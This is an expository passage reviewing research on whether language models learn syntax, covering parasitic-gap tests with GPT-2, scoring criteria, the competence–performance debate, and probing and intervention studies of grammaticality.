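Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2024), tested several models on parasitic gaps and another rare construction. They argued that the models' failures support the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, since every speaker of English learns a rule that a general-purpose learner failed to learn from plenty of text.

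Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, objected to the test sentences. One was "I know who John's talking to is about to annoy soon". "John's talking" is meant to be a noun phrase, as in "John's singing", but it can also mean "John is talking", which makes the sentence ungrammatical. The researchers first removed the items with this ambiguity. They then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write ten new items with a simpler structure, such as "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon", and checked them by hand.

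They scored GPT-2 in two ways. Let Δ be the surprisal of an object after the main verb minus the surprisal of the adverb that follows the verb when there is no object. In the new items, these words are "Anna" and "soon", after "amuse". The direct criterion requires Δ to be positive after "who", which means the model assigns a higher probability to the gap than to the object. The relative criterion requires Δ to be larger after "who" than after "that".

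| Test items | Number | Direct criterion (%) | Relative criterion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues' original items | 8,064 | 5.6 | 68.8 |
| Without the ambiguous items | 5,760 | 7.0 | 72.9 |
| New items | 10 | 60 | 80 |

Pistotti and colleagues concluded that the earlier verdict on GPT-2 may have been premature. The rise from 5.6 to 60 per cent is too large to be chance even with ten items, but it may have little to do with parasitic gaps. The object in the original example is "you", one of the most common words after a verb like "annoy", whereas the new items use a name such as "Anna", which is much less expected. This change raises Δ regardless of what the model has learned about gaps.

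The relative criterion removes this problem, because the same object appears after "who" and after "that". On that criterion, the success rate rises only from 69 to 80 per cent. A model with a true success rate of 69 per cent would get at least eight of ten items right more than a third of the time. The new items therefore show that the direct criterion is very sensitive to the choice of words, but they do not yet show that GPT-2 had learned the construction. More items, with ratings from native speakers, would help settle whether it had.

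The way a score is calculated can also exaggerate a failure. Niu and Penn (2020), in *Grammaticality and Language Modelling*, re-examined a test of reflexive pronouns in which a model passed a set of sentences if its average score for the ungrammatical ones was lower than for both kinds of grammatical sentence. In 90 per cent of the sets that models failed, the scores of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences did not differ significantly. The same was true of 44 per cent of the sets they passed. Many sets were small, so a significance test would often miss a real difference, but a pass or fail on a small set is also weak evidence.

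Niu and Penn recommend computing the point-biserial correlation between the grammatical label and the model's score over all the sentences in an experiment. It is 1 when the two groups separate perfectly and 0 when they do not separate at all. In their example, two models both had 100 per cent accuracy, but their correlations were 0.25 and 0.73. The correlation reflects the size of a model's preferences, so it can distinguish a model that consistently prefers the wrong form from one that has almost no preference.

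If a model still fails after the test sentences and scoring have been improved, retraining can help explain why. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure* cites Lan and colleagues' finding that models trained on small corpora struggled with these constructions unless the training text included enough additional examples. The models could learn the rule, but the original text gave them too little evidence for it. This is compatible with Lan and colleagues' argument, which concerns what a learner can infer from ordinary text, but it rules out the stronger claim that such networks cannot represent the rule.

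### Competence and performance

Claims that a model has human-like grammar depend on linguists' distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. People make slips, so linguists infer competence from speakers' judgments of carefully built sentences.

Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, argue that the inference from test results to competence does not carry over from people to models. The tests were designed for people, and models neither acquire language as people do nor have competence in the human sense. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, but by different means, so similar results do not imply similar processes. Callegari and Simonsen accept tests as measures of a model's performance and object only to conclusions about its competence.

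*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* summarises another objection, that a preference for the grammatical sentence may reflect only likelihood. Critics also point to cases in which a model prefers a likely but ungrammatical continuation to a grammatical one.

On the other side, Gulordava and colleagues tentatively concluded from the nonsense sentences that their LSTMs had built abstract grammatical representations. Wilcox and colleagues describe three ways to use such results, and only one of them treats the model as a theory of human grammar:

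- A model can be a counterexample. If a general-purpose learner acquires a rule from text, then the rule does not require innate knowledge of syntax. This needs a training text comparable to a child's experience. GPT-2's text amounted to about eight human lifetimes of language, at 11 million words a year.
- A model can show that syntax emerges from the pressure to communicate or to express meaning, with word prediction as a stand-in for that pressure.
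- A model can itself be a theory of what speakers know, which linguists can test through its predictions about new sentences.

Callegari and Simonsen's argument is strong against the third use, because a high score does not show that a model and a person reach their answers in the same way. It is weaker against the first, which needs only a general-purpose learner that ends up with the right generalisation. Tests designed for people can still reveal something about what a model has learned, because removing clues from meaning, frequency and word position restricts the procedures that could produce a high score, in a network as well as in a brain. Researchers can report these results without the word "competence", which adds a claim about the human mind that the results cannot support by themselves.

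Claiming that a model is human-like requires comparing it with people in more detail than an average score allows. Gulordava and colleagues found that the LSTM was most confident of the right answer on the sentences that the Italian speakers most often got right. Wilcox and colleagues found a subtler match in "The woman given a sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet". "Given" cannot be the main verb, yet both GPT-2 and human readers had some difficulty at "tripped", as if they had misread "given" as "gave". A shared and unexpected difficulty is better evidence of similarity than a shared success, though Wilcox and colleagues note that it is unclear how a model would make such a reinterpretation. Other results count against a close match. For example, GPT-2 has trouble with "herself", and models react only slightly to errors that slow people down considerably.

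What a score shows also depends on the amount of training text. Yang (2025) trained Transformers on text matched to children's experience in quantity and kind, and tested them on five phenomena important in language acquisition research. The models generalised after as few as 10 million words, but learned less efficiently than children. This supports the claim that a general-purpose learner can acquire some of these rules, but not that it learns them as a child does.

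### What the inside of a model adds

Models with different internal mechanisms can get the same behavioural score. For example, two models could have the same BLiMP score even if one uses a general process for agreement and the other uses separate tricks for each construction. Researchers can look for mechanisms shared across constructions by examining a model's units, the individual numbers that make up its internal activity at each layer.

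Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they found the 1 per cent of units whose activity differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they repeated this on separate halves of a set, 63 to 95 per cent of the units were the same. When they randomly split grammatical sentences into two groups and labelled one group ungrammatical, the overlap was about 1 per cent.

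They then set the selected units to zero and tested the model on pairs they had not used to find them. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 when they set the same number of random units to zero. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. The units therefore contribute to the preference in some models, but there is little sign that they do in DeepSeek's.

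Their main finding concerns three types of agreement: between a word like "this" and its noun, between subject and verb, and between a pronoun like "herself" and what it refers to. Units for one type overlapped with those for the others by 15 to 23 per cent, but with those for other phenomena by only 6 to 8 per cent. No unit was in the top 1 per cent for all 67 sets. This suggests that the models use some of the same units for different types of agreement but have no general-purpose syntax units.

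Part of the sharing of units between different types of agreement may reflect a response to unexpected words in general. As a control, the researchers looked for units that responded when they replaced a noun or verb in a grammatical sentence with another of similar length and frequency, which changes the meaning but not the grammar. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent, close to the lower end of the range for different types of agreement. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the shared units matter for agreement as a whole.

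*Linear representations of grammaticality* (July 2026) addresses the objection that models track only likelihood. The researchers studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe averages the model's internal vectors for grammatical sentences (**μ**₁) and for ungrammatical ones (**μ**₀), and uses the difference between the two averages as a direction:

$$\boldsymbol{\theta} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_0 \qquad\qquad \text{label } \mathbf{x} \text{ grammatical if } \boldsymbol{\theta} \cdot \mathbf{x} > 0$$

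Such a simple probe has little capacity to learn grammar from its training sentences, so its success is more likely to reflect the model. The researchers built it from 1,600 sentences in linguistics publications and tested it on BLiMP. They counted a set as a success if the probe's accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes built with shuffled labels, and by at least five points. The share of successful sets rose from 13 per cent in the smallest model to 94 per cent in Qwen3-14B. The threshold is low, since 55 per cent accuracy could meet it, and the probe's accuracy on English averaged only about 67 per cent in the five best models.

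The controls are the most informative part of the study:

- **Timing.** Probes found nothing at the word before an error, where the two sentences do not yet differ in grammaticality, and succeeded at the error itself.
- **Likelihood.** The researchers built a probe from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the direction had tracked likelihood, accuracy on new sentences would have collapsed. It fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.
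- **Plausibility.** Probes built from plausible sentences were on average only 1.1 points less accurate on implausible ones.
- **Other rules.** A probe built from one BLiMP set often worked on sets that test different rules, although it was more accurate on the same rule.
- **Other languages.** Probes built from English sentences also worked on French, German, Hebrew, Russian and Chinese to varying degrees. They transferred well in Llama models and poorly in Qwen3-4B and one of the OLMo models.

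These results weaken the likelihood objection considerably, because they show a signal that remains when probability and grammaticality conflict. They do not show that the models use the signal, because the researchers adjusted the probes but never changed the models' internal activity to see whether predictions changed. According to Graichen and colleagues, only 19 per cent of the work on syntax in Transformers intervenes in this way.

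One study found no units common to all of BLiMP, and the other found a direction that works across much of it. Both findings can be true, because a direction can draw on small contributions from thousands of units, none of which stands out. A model may also detect different errors with different units and then combine the results into a general sign that something is wrong.

Interventions can also show whether a model generalises between constructions. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) applied one to filler-gap dependencies in a model trained on BabyLM's 100 million words. The method, distributed alignment search, looks for a part of the model's internal activity that carries the relevant information, such as whether the sentence has a filler. Researchers replace that part with its value from another sentence and check whether the next-word predictions change accordingly. If a part found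 with questions ("what did the nurse administer?") also controls predictions in sentences like "This medicine, the nurse administered", the two constructions share a mechanism.

The constructions did share a mechanism, but the strength of its effect varied between constructions and individual sentences. The effect was strong when the model had trained on the full corpus and absent when it had trained on only about as much text as a child hears. This helps explain the partial success in *Mind the Gap*. A model can use one mechanism for several constructions and still apply it unevenly, which neither a single behavioural score nor a probe would reveal.

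### Matching the claim to the evidence

| Claim about a model | Evidence it needs | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It prefers the grammatical form in these sentences | Matched pairs, a stated scoring rule and chance level, enough items | A simple word-position rule scores as high |
| It has learned the rule | Success with nonsense sentences, a long list of verbs, misleading first nouns and unrelated text before the pair | High accuracy only on likely verbs or plausible sentences |
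| It will write grammatical text | A high model-weighted score over the verbs it would produce | Much of its probability goes to wrong forms |
| It generalises | Success on related constructions and on exceptions to the rule, ideally with known training text | Success on islands but failure on parasitic gaps |
| It lacks the rule | Failure on sentences that native speakers accept, under more than one scoring rule, with clear preferences for the wrong form | Better items or a control for word frequency removes the failure |
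| Its design cannot learn the rule | Failure even after training on many examples of the construction | Added examples lead to success |
| A child could learn the rule without innate syntax | Success by a general-purpose model trained on a child's amount and kind of text | The ability appears only after far more text |
| Its grammar is like a person's | The same successes, errors and difficulties as people on the same sentences, of similar size | Equal averages with different errors |
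| It uses one mechanism for several constructions | Changing the shared part of its internal activity changes predictions in all of them | The change affects only one construction |
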